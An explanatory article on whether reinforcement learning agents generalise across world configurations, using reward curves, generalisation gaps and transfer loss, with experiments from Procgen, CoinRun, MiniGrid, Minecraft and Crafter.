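# Do reinforcement learning agents generalise across configurations of an open-ended world, and what do reward curves show about it?

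## What a reward curve measures and what generalisation requires

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which in most research is a simulation, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a grid of squares with walls and food. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the pixels on a screen or the contents of nearby squares), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. An episode is a series of these steps that ends when the agent dies, finishes or runs out of time. The total reward from one episode is the return, and training adjusts the agent to increase its return.

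Training changes the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. Researchers usually track its progress with a reward curve, which plots average return against the amount of training. If the curve climbs and levels off near the maximum, the agent has become good at something, but the curve alone doesn't show whether the same agent would cope with less food, more enemies or a larger map.

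### How the agents learn

Most agents in this field are model-free, meaning they learn directly which actions to take, without a second network that predicts how the world will change next. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that situation. It changes the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

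Large updates can ruin a working policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common model-free algorithm, therefore limits how far each update can move the policy, and it reuses each batch of experience several times (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*). PPO learns only from the worlds the agent trains in, so it strengthens habits that earn reward there, whether or not they are useful elsewhere.

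Many agents also need memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes ForageWorld, a simulated foraging arena of 96 by 96 squares in which the agent sees a window of only 9 by 11, about one per cent of the arena. A recurrent network can keep track of water that is no longer in view because it carries an internal state from each step to the next, which a policy that reacts only to the current window can't do. More importantly for generalisation, an agent that remembers what has happened so far can work out what kind of world it is in and adjust within the episode, with no change to its weights.

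### A family of worlds

To talk about generalisation at all, one needs more than one world. The usual formalism starts from a family of environments indexed by a configuration c. The configuration fixes whatever is adjustable: the size of the map, the amount of food, the number of enemies, the strength of gravity, the colours. Many worlds also use procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds a new layout from a random seed for each episode, and then the seed counts as part of c too. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call c the context and require it to stay fixed within an episode. (That is a simplification. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a robot's battery drains and the ground under it changes while it works.)

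Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in configuration c. The expectation is there because both the policy and the world may involve chance. During training the agent meets configurations drawn from some distribution, p_train. So the height of the reward curve at a given moment is an estimate of

average of J(π, c) over c drawn from p_train

and of nothing else. Configurations that p_train leaves out don't appear in the formula. Two policies can agree exactly on this average and differ by any amount elsewhere.

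In a toy example from Biedenkapp, the configuration is a single bit that the agent can't see. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the action differs from the bit and 0 if it matches. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent trains only in configuration 0. It learns to play 1 every time, and its reward curve rises to the maximum of 100. In configuration 1, the same policy earns a total reward of 0.

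Even within the training range, the curve shows only the average reward across configurations. An agent that scores 60 in every configuration has the same curve as one that scores 100 in half of them and 20 in the rest.

The obvious remedy is to keep some configurations out of training and test on those. If the agent gets no further training there, the result measures zero-shot generalisation. The usual summary is the generalisation gap:

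GenGap(π) = average of J(π, c) over training configurations − average of J(π, c) over held-out configurations

The gap between training and test scores is useful but easy to misread. An agent that acts at random will probably have a gap near zero because it does equally badly everywhere. The gap may also be small despite a failure to generalise if rewards are easier to get in the test worlds than in the training worlds. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, not in place of it. They consider it useful when predictability matters, because an agent with a lower test score but a much smaller gap is less likely to perform unexpectedly when deployed.

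### Harder world or worse transfer?

Suppose an agent averages 80 in its training world and 50 in a world with half the food. The drop doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to generalise, because there might not be enough food for any agent to score 80.

In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the standard version of a very simple task, swinging up a pendulum. They then scaled each physical setting, one at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value. Changes to the starting angle and starting speed barely affected the agent's score, but some changes to gravity, the pendulum's length or its maximum speed lowered it sharply. They note, though, that some of the altered pendulums lower the best attainable return, and that extreme settings can make the task impossible. The drop in score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the loss is due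 to the agent.

What separates the two causes is a reference agent, trained directly in the test configuration. Its score shows roughly what is attainable there. Then

transfer loss = J(reference agent, c) − J(transferred agent, c)

and the rest of the drop reflects the harder world. In the example above, if the reference agent scores 55 with half the food, then 25 of the 30 lost points come from the scarcity and only 5 from poor transfer. If it scores 78, the split is 2 and 28, and the same drop from 80 to 50 means something quite different. (The split assumes that the transferred agent was about as well trained for its home world as the reference agent is for the new one.)

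This is close to what Benjamins and colleagues call the optimality gap, the average distance between the best possible return and the return a policy actually gets. The best possible return is usually unknown, so they use the return of a specialist trained on each configuration instead. They tested this on CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They drew 64 pole lengths from a range around the standard one, trained a specialist on each, and trained one general agent on all 64 without telling it the length. The general agent trailed the specialists by at least 30 points of return, which they did not consider a huge decrease. Yet it completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, so the difference in average return understated how often it failed.

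The general agent had trained on every one of those lengths, so this experiment measures how much performance is lost when one policy covers many configurations. The loss would probably be larger on held-out lengths.

A reference agent may not have reached the best attainable score, in which case the transfer loss comes out too small, or even negative. Benjamins and colleagues note this uncertainty and add that the estimate also depends on how many configurations one samples. In worlds built from seeds, the reference agent should also train on many seeds with the same settings. Otherwise it can memorise one layout and achieve a score that no agent new to that layout could reach. Training reference agents takes at least one extra run per test configuration, which is presumably why many studies skip it.

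A transfer loss can reflect missing information rather than bad learning. In the game with the hidden bit, a specialist earns 100 in either configuration, while a single policy with no memory and no view of the bit can't average more than 50 across the two. *Contextualize Me* gives the general result that a policy that is optimal in every configuration is only guaranteed to exist if it receives the configuration as an input. Memory can often make up for the missing input. In this game, a recurrent agent that receives its own past rewards can try an action, see whether it was rewarded, and switch if it wasn't, which loses it at most one point in a hundred.

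### Three kinds of new configuration

"New" covers tests of very different difficulty, and Kirk and colleagues offer the most useful way of sorting them.

The mildest test of generalisation changes only the seed, so the agent faces new worlds from the same generator with the same settings. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full distribution of levels. A weaker version is to train on all the seeds except a few held back for testing. Kirk and colleagues think this weaker version can detect memorisation but little else. They still want it to be the default for all of reinforcement learning, because the older practice of testing on the training levels can't detect even memorisation.

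The next kind of test changes settings within the ranges used in training. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. Training varies one setting at a time between 0.5 and 1 and keeps the other at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation, because the agent has practised within that range. A test with both at 0.5 is harder, because the agent has met each value but never the two together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In a survival world, the equivalent would be scarce food and many enemies at once, after training that varied only one at a time.

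The hardest case is extrapolation, where settings fall outside the training ranges, such as friction at 0.2 or gravity at 1.5. Kirk and colleagues argue, without proving it, that standard methods are unlikely to generalise at all here, since there is no reason to expect correct behaviour at values the agent has never seen. They expect wider variation in training to help, even when the test values still lie outside it. They also distinguish settings with a natural order, such as the number of enemies, from those without one, such as colour schemes or types of object. Extrapolation is harder for unordered settings because there is no trend for the policy to continue.

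If a single seed determines everything about a test world, an experimenter can generate another world but can't generate the same world with less food. Controlled comparisons need a generator whose settings the experimenter can change. Kirk and colleagues favour a mixture, in which random generation supplies variety and the experimenter controls the features under study.

Some current work tests agents in conditions that differ increasingly from training. *VIGOR* (2026) trains agents to control simulated robot arms in clean scenes only, then tests them, without further training, under easy, hard and extreme visual distractions. A graded test shows where performance starts to drop. But these tests change only how the scene looks, so a good result is little evidence of how the agents would handle heavier objects or a longer reach.

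### Why no list of tests covers an open-ended world

Researchers use "open-ended" loosely. In reinforcement learning, it generally means a large, varied environment with no single final task, where an agent keeps meeting new situations and can succeed in many ways. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that open-ended tasks grow as the agent learns and require combinations of skills.

Two papers define open-endedness more strictly. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) calls a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer considers new over an infinite horizon. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) requires the output to be both novel and learnable. Novel means that however much the observer has studied, some later output is always harder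 to predict. Learnable means that studying more of the past makes future output easier to predict. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, and one that jumps between unrelated channels isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Under the strict definitions of open-endedness, new situations never stop appearing, so no finite list of test configurations can cover them all. Sigaud and colleagues trace this idea to Reader, who argued in 1969 that comparing a machine with the human intellect task by task could never prove it intelligent, since "the process would not terminate".

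Most simulated worlds aren't open-ended in that sense, but this hardly makes complete testing more practical. Hughes and colleagues count the agent trained in XLand2, a family of 3D worlds and games, as only finitely open-ended, because novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Yet XLand2 has 25 billion task variants, and testing each for one second would take nearly 800 years. Even a smaller world with ten settings of ten values each has ten billion configurations.

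Every evaluation tests a sample of configurations and supports conclusions about the distribution they came from. A thousand random configurations can give a good estimate of the average return but may easily miss the one combination in a hundred thousand where the agent walks into lava. How the experimenter chooses the sample and which settings vary across it matter at least as much as its size.

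### How the field came to test agents where they trained

Reward curves gained their authority because early deep reinforcement learning had no separate test stage. Textbooks pose the problem as collecting as much reward as possible in one environment, and the popular benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, scored agents in the environment they had trained on. This is reasonable for an agent that will only ever play that one game, because the training and test configurations are identical and the generalisation gap is zero by definition.

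Researchers did worry about one form of cheating, which was memorising a sequence of actions. An algorithm called Brute searched for good sequences and replayed them without looking at the screen, and at one point it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness to the evaluation. With "sticky actions", for example, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which is enough to make a memorised sequence fail.

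Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this safeguard didn't work for neural networks. Their agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones in small mazes, each with a maximum return of 2.1. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. Throughout training, a separate process ran the current network on mazes it had never trained on, so each reward curve had a matching test curve.

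They also ran a memorisation test. In the training mazes, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability and kept the result fixed for that maze. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance carries no information about its value. An agent can then score well on the training mazes only by memorising which objects are good in which maze, and it cannot perform well on new mazes. The results below are for the simplest mazes and a standard image-processing network, averaged over the three best agents in each condition.

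| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training return | Normal rewards: return on new mazes | Random rewards: training return | Random rewards: return on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four training returns reach the maximum, but on new mazes the agents range from useless to perfect. The height of their reward curves therefore doesn't show which agents generalise better. The random-reward columns show how agents can reach high training returns without generalising: their networks have enough capacity to memorise arbitrary facts about a thousand mazes almost without error. The overfitted agents still scored highly on the training mazes with sticky actions and random starting positions, because they had memorised the mazes rather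 than a sequence of moves and could recover from small deviations.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found related behaviour at the same time in simulated physics. In one of their tasks, an arm must throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. An agent trained on a single random seed at first improved slightly on unseen seeds, then got worse on them as it fitted its training seed more closely. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often below random play on others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap between performance on training mazes and unseen ones, even after training on 20,000 random mazes.

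Separate training and test levels have since become common, but Biedenkapp still describes agents in 2026 as typically failing to transfer to settings even slightly different from their training environment. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, complain that evaluation still consists of running agents in many unseen environments and counting successes. This takes a lot of computation, and when an agent fails, the count doesn't show which of its actions was the mistake.

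## Training in one world, a few worlds or many

The agent with the higher reward curve may still do worse on new layouts, even though changing only the layout or starting position is the mildest test.

### Hunting sheep from a hundred starts or ten million

In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents to hunt sheep in Minecraft, a video game set in a huge, procedurally generated world of blocks. The starting states varied in the agent's equipment, the creatures nearby, the type of landscape, and the number of sheep and their distance. Each agent trained for 25 million steps on a fixed set of starting states, and the sets ranged in size from 100 to 10 million. Each agent then played 100 test episodes drawn from the full range of states.

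As the training set grew, the training curves fell and the test scores rose. Agents with small training sets overfitted strongly, and it took as many as 10 million states to close the gap between training and test scores. Choosing between these agents by their training curves would have tended to favour the ones that hunted worst in new situations.

With 100 starting states, an agent can learn what to do in each of them, such as turning left in one and walking straight ahead in another. This scores higher than a general method of finding sheep, which sometimes has to search. With millions of states, the agent rarely meets the same start twice, so its training score drops to what its general method can achieve. Getting less practice on each state probably lowers the training score further. But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because it would lower the test score too.

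The agent with the largest set, 10 million starting states, can have encountered only a small part of it. Its 25 million training steps average two and a half per state, and a hunt takes far longer than that. In effect, nearly every episode began from a new state, so the agent's reward curve already measured performance on unfamiliar states. A somewhat smaller set might have worked just as well.

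Even with more variety in training, the agents never learned to look around before setting off, although sheep sometimes start behind them, out of view. Larger training sets also stopped improving the test score beyond a critical size. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this marks an upper limit on the agents' ability to generalise. The plateau may just reflect the length of training, since an agent can't learn from extra states it has no time to visit.

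### How many levels it takes

In 2018, researchers were already measuring how the gap changed with the number of training levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin at the end of the level. Agents trained for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited number. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small image-processing network and by agents with a deeper one.

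| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When the number of training levels increases from 100 to unlimited, the small network's training score falls by about 9 points and its score on new levels rises by 23, the same pattern as in Minecraft. The deeper network's score on new levels rises by 32 points, while its training score barely changes. A falling training curve is therefore no more reliable than a rising one as a sign of generalisation.

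This is clearer in a harder variant with several coins scattered over platforms. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 1,600 levels the scores were 10.4 and 8.9, and with 102,400 levels both were about 13.8. Training scores were therefore almost the same with 100 levels as with 102,400, but only the agents trained on 102,400 did well on new levels. The paper attributes the recovery in training score to the mix of difficulty in the generated levels. Easier levels help the agent learn skills that work across many levels, and those skills then raise its training score.

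Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores rose with the number of levels once the set passed a certain size.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels instead of random ones. An agent moved on when it completed a level and started again from the first when it failed, much as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, "giving an illusion of meaningful progress". When they were tested on shuffled levels, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

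The number of training worlds an agent needs also depends on the kind of agent. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model-free agent generalised about as well as a planning agent, but only when every training episode was a different task. Such varied training is easy to provide in a simulator but generally infeasible elsewhere. Some researchers have since trained agents on millions of tasks. A good score on new levels doesn't establish what an agent is pursuing. For example, CoinRun agents may run past a coin that the experimenter has moved.

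A test score also needs a comparison with random play, which few studies provide. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, scored PPO agents and random play on the same levels of eight Procgen games. The agents had trained on 200 levels. In Heist, after 8 million training steps, they averaged 2.88 on held-out levels and random play averaged 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Eight million steps is a short run for Procgen, so Keshari extended the training to 25 million. The return on training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play on those levels, but the return on held-out levels didn't change.

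### When the agent knows only one world

Whether an agent trained in a single world can cope elsewhere depends largely on which world it was. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, used 18 environments from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds ranging from empty rooms to mazes with keys and locked doors. Schraner trained separate PPO agents for 10 million steps in one environment each and tested every agent in all 18. A success earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. The table shows a selection of the results; the home return, earned in the agent's training environment, is the best of three runs.

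| Training environment | Return at home | Share of the 18 solved | Returns summed over all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, 6×6 | 0.97 | 28% | 3.25 |
| Empty room, 8×8 | 0.96 | 22% | 0.32 |
| Locked door and key, 6×6 | 0.94 | 39% | 2.58 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.17 | 56% | 2.41 |
| Two small rooms | 0.14 | 56% | 1.48 |
| Four small rooms in a row | 0.0 | 39% | 0.66 |
| Empty room, 16×16 | 0.0 | 6% | 0.02 |

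An agent's return in its training environment is a poor guide to how it will do in other environments. The agent trained in the 8×8 empty room scored almost perfectly there but solved 22% of the set. The agent trained in the four connected rooms did badly there but solved 56%. The four-room environment places both the agent and the goal at random, which may be why its agent coped with more of the other environments.

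These percentages overstate how well the agents did, though. Schraner counts an environment as solved if the average return is above zero, so one success in 100 episodes is enough. Several agents that earned nothing in the environment they trained in still "solved" over a quarter of the set, probably because an agent wandering around a small room sometimes reaches the goal by chance. A random-play score would help here too. The lowest figure, 6%, isn't good evidence about narrow training either, since that agent failed even in the room it trained in, probably because its training settings were badly chosen. Agents that trained on a changing selection of the environments solved 56% to 67%, but they had already practised in the environments used for the test.

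This unevenness was useful in *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which describes an attempt to predict generalisation from a network's weights. The researchers needed examples of both good and bad generalisers, so they trained each MiniGrid agent on one environment and tested it on 1,000 others. They avoided training on several environments because the scores would then have clustered around the average, with no zeros.

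*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, June 2026) compares training in single worlds with training in a planned series of worlds. Liu and David built Burning Forest, an 8-by-8 grid world in which a fire engine has to cross from one corner to the other. The engine earns 10 points for arriving and 1 for visiting water, and loses 0.1 for driving over vegetation. If it enters a burning square, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. A search algorithm generated five easier maps, E1 to E5, from a hard one, E6. Some agents trained for 300,000 steps on one map. Others followed a curriculum of increasingly hard maps that finished with E6, training for 50,000 steps on each.

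During training, the agents trained on only one of E1, E2, E4 or E5 accumulated more reward than the curriculum agents. In 3,000 test episodes on E6, they never reached the goal, and their average return was −1.0, the penalty for driving into a fire. Four of the five curriculum agents reached the goal every time, with an average return of 10.2, but the fifth, which had trained only on E5 and E6, never reached it.

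This is weaker evidence about generalisation than it looks, because the curriculum agents had practised on the test map and the agents with more reward had earned it on easier maps. The agents also used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state and has no neural network. Such an agent presumably can't apply what it learns about fire on one square to other squares, so on a new map it can do little more than repeat its old route.

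The experiment is more useful for showing how a weak reference agent shrinks the transfer loss. An agent trained only on E6 for the full 300,000 steps also never reached the goal, and its average return was 0. The E1 agent's transfer loss is 0 − (−1), or 1 point, when measured against that agent, but 11.2 points when measured against a successful curriculum agent.

Liu and David also trained agents on 30 random series of six maps. Average success on E6 ranged from 10% with short training to 63% with long training, while the planned curriculum reached 100% in every case. Sorting the random series from easy to hard made almost no difference, so the choice of maps seems to matter more than their order. The difficulty scores were also unreliable. E3 had only three burning squares and a middling score, yet the agent trained on it alone did not earn a positive reward.

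### What an agent gains by recognising a level

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain mathematically why reusing training levels harms generalisation. They treat each level as an instance, a fixed rule that always gives the same response to the same sequence of actions. If the agent can tell which instance it is in, it can use facts that an agent new to the level could not know. In CoinRun, for example, it can take a running jump because it has learned that the landing place is safe. They compare this to speed-running, where a human player memorises a level to finish it as fast as possible.

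An agent may identify the level from its background picture, or from an event such as meeting two enemies before the first platform. Memory makes the problem harder, because an agent with a limited view relies on past observations, and these also help it identify the level.

Their proof covers the best level-specific policy and the best general one. On the training levels, the level-specific policy scores at least as well as the general one. On new levels the order reverses. Maximising training reward can therefore push an agent away from the policy that its designers want, even when the training levels are a fair sample of all levels. They also derive an upper bound on the gap:

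average size of the gap ≤ √(2C² × M / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, C is the width of the range of possible returns, and M measures how much information the trained policy contains about its particular training levels. If M stays constant, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. Lowering M also tightens it. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict the size of the gap in a given game.

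Their CoinRun results fit the theory. Out of a maximum return of 10, an agent trained on 500 levels scored 9.74 in training and 7.47 on new levels, while one trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 in training and 9.05 on new levels. On training levels that both completed, the second agent took about 4.7 steps longer on average, in episodes of around 45 to 50 steps. Results varied widely between levels, but the average difference is what one would expect if the first agent was speed-running and the second was playing cautiously.

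### Not knowing which world it is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe a difficulty besides memorisation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They argue that even an agent that has learned everything it can from its training worlds should behave differently in a new world than it did in training, because it can't be sure how the new world works.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so peeking is worse in all of those zoos, and training reward alone would never lead the robot to prefer it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking is the better strategy.

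The map contains all the information the robot needs, so strictly speaking nothing is hidden. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read unfamiliar maps, and the effect is the same as if the otters' location were hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. The training worlds rule out some possibilities about how the environment works and leave many others open. Imagine that each test episode draws one of the remaining possibilities, according to its probability, without telling the agent which. If the agent starts from accurate prior probabilities, then

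expected test return of π = average of J(π, M) over the possible environments M, given the training evidence

The policy that maximises this average is the best available for unfamiliar worlds. It may differ greatly from the policy that maximises reward in the training worlds.

They tested the idea with a guessing task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so on an unfamiliar picture it either succeeded at once or repeated the same mistake. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked through the alternatives by elimination, had the same training score as the standard algorithm but did better on new pictures.

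As a made-up example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that a picture shows a shirt and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a coat. An episode allows 100 guesses, and each wrong guess loses one point. Always answering "shirt" loses 10 points on average, because one time in ten all 100 guesses are wrong. Trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.1 on average. An agent without memory can't rule out an answer it has already tried, so its best plan is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. It then guesses "shirt" three times out of four and loses about 0.6 on average. None of these policies loses any points on a picture whose label the agent already knows, so they can't be told apart from the training curve.

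An agent facing an unfamiliar world should therefore adjust as it goes, or act somewhat randomly if it has no memory. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation, so adding the same amount everywhere isn't a general solution.

Keshari's results suggest that randomness in choosing actions matters in practice. A tester can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the Procgen game Miner, sampling gave a return of 5.93 on held-out levels, while always taking the most probable action gave 0.60, which is below the 1.17 of random play. Keshari didn't isolate the cause, but one plausible reason is that an agent that always takes the most probable action repeats a failing route, while a more random one would eventually get out. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Of the 11 published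 Procgen codebases that test on held-out levels, nine don't state which method they use at the point where they run the test.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 mazes from Procgen's Maze game, its return on new mazes fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. They then trained four policies on overlapping samples of the mazes and penalised each for disagreeing with a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. This avoided the decline. With the usual 200 training levels, the method beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish.

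## A survival game with changed numbers and appearances of objects

Most of the tests so far changed only a world's layout or the agent's starting state. The survival game Crafter allows harder tests, because an experimenter can change the amount of food, the number of enemies, and how everything looks without changing the rules.

### Crafter and its score

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode has a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees an area nine cells wide and seven high, with its health and inventory displayed underneath, and chooses among 17 actions. It has to eat, drink and sleep while fending off zombies on the grass and skeletons in the caves.

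There are 22 achievements, such as drinking water, collecting wood and defeating a zombie. Many depend on others. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. To make that pickaxe, it needs a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, which the agent can only collect with a wooden pickaxe. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 points for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it regains.

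The return is therefore roughly the number of achievements unlocked per episode. But Crafter's official score is a different quantity:

score = exp[ (1/22) × sum of ln(1 + sᵢ) ] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. Going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes adds 0.69 to the sum, while going from 90% to 95% on collecting wood adds only 0.05.

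Agents with the same return can have very different scores. Suppose one agent always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the other 11, while another unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes. Both earn about 11 points per episode, so their reward curves end at the same height, but the first has a score of about 9 and the second a score of 50. Hafner warns that the two measures can rank agents differently. For comparison, human experts scored 50.5 and an agent choosing random actions scored 1.6.

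Each episode of Crafter has a new map, but the standard protocol uses the same generator and settings for every map. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore points out that Crafter doesn't test generalisation to new environments.

### Changing the numbers

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) added such a test, called CrafterOOD (for "out-of-distribution"). It consists of 15 altered versions of the game, some of which change the number of objects and others their appearance.

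They compared six types of agent, each trained with PPO for 1 million steps on ten random seeds. PPO-CNN uses a small, standard image-processing network, and PPO-SPCNN uses a far larger one that keeps the image at full resolution. LSTM-CNN and LSTM-SPCNN add a recurrent network for memory. OC-SA and OC-CA are "object-centric" agents, which divide the image into pieces and learn which pieces to attend to. None of these is a weak baseline. For example, careful tuning had raised PPO-CNN's score in the ordinary game to 10.3, from the 4.6 that Hafner reported for PPO.

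The table gives the average number of each object in the six settings.

| Setting | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ×4 | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Easy ×2 | 380 | 102 | 46 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Default | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Hard ×2 | 95 | 27 | 13 | 33 | 19 |
| Hard ×4 | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |
| Mixed ×4 | 764 | 206 | 100 | 60 | 38 |

With PPO-CNN, the simplest of the six, agents trained in the easy ×4 world scored 13.1 there, and agents trained in the default world scored about 10.3 there. But the easy-world agents scored only 8.8 in the default world, so the training scores rank the two groups in the wrong order for that world. The 1.5-point difference there is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

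The easy-world agents' score falls from 13.1 in the easy world to 8.8 in the default world. The default-world agents, which can serve as reference agents here, score 10.3 in the default world. So 2.8 of the 4.3 points lost reflect the default world's greater difficulty, and the other 1.5 are the transfer loss.

The move in the opposite direction looks like a success. Default-world agents scored 11.3 in the easy ×4 world, a point more than in the world they trained in, so their generalisation gap is negative. But agents that trained in the easy ×4 world scored 13.1 there, which means that the default-world agents had a transfer loss of 1.8 points. They did better because the world was easier, and they failed to take full advantage of it. (The size of this loss is uncertain. In another pairing, PPO-CNN agents trained in the same easy ×4 world averaged 14.6.)

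To help show how general the wrong ranking is, the next table lists each type of agent's score in the default world after training in each of four worlds. The scores for default training are averages of the three reported results.

| Agent | Trained in default | Trained in easy ×2 | Trained in easy ×4 | Trained in mixed ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-CNN | 10.3 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| PPO-SPCNN | 11.3 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
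| LSTM-CNN | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| LSTM-SPCNN | 12.0 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| OC-SA | 11.3 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| OC-CA | 10.1 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

In every row, the agents trained in the three altered worlds had higher training scores than the agents trained in the default world. But in the default world, all six types of agent did worse after training in the mixed world than after training in the default world, and five did worse after training in the easy ×4 world. After training in the easy ×2 world, which is only slightly easier than the default, five of the six types did at least as well in the default world as those trained there.

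A plausible reason is that agents in the easy ×2 world survive longer and practise more of the later achievements within their million steps, while still meeting enough danger to learn to deal with it. In the easy ×4 world there are only three zombies and food is plentiful, so agents have little need to learn defence or foraging. Stanić and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

OC-SA is the exception in the easy ×4 column. Its transfer loss is negative because the reference agents were still far from the best attainable score after 1 million steps. PPO-CNN, for example, reached 29.1 in the ordinary game after 20 million steps. The CrafterOOD results come from agents at an early stage of learning, and longer training could shrink or increase the transfer losses.

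### The fall from easy to hard

The largest drop came in a separate pairing, where agents trained in the easy ×4 world and then played in the hard ×4 world, which had roughly a sixteenth of the resources and 16 times the enemies. PPO-CNN fell from 14.6 to 3.0, and the other five types fell to between 3.0 and 4.9.

Stanić and colleagues report no agent trained in the hard world, so we can't tell how much of the 11.6-point drop is a failure to generalise. Transfer loss would account for 7 of the lost points if such an agent scored 10, but only 1 if it scored 4. They note that all 22 achievements remain possible in every setting, so the maximum score doesn't change. But rewards are rarer when there are fewer trees and cows, so an agent might learn to achieve less in the hard world in a million steps.

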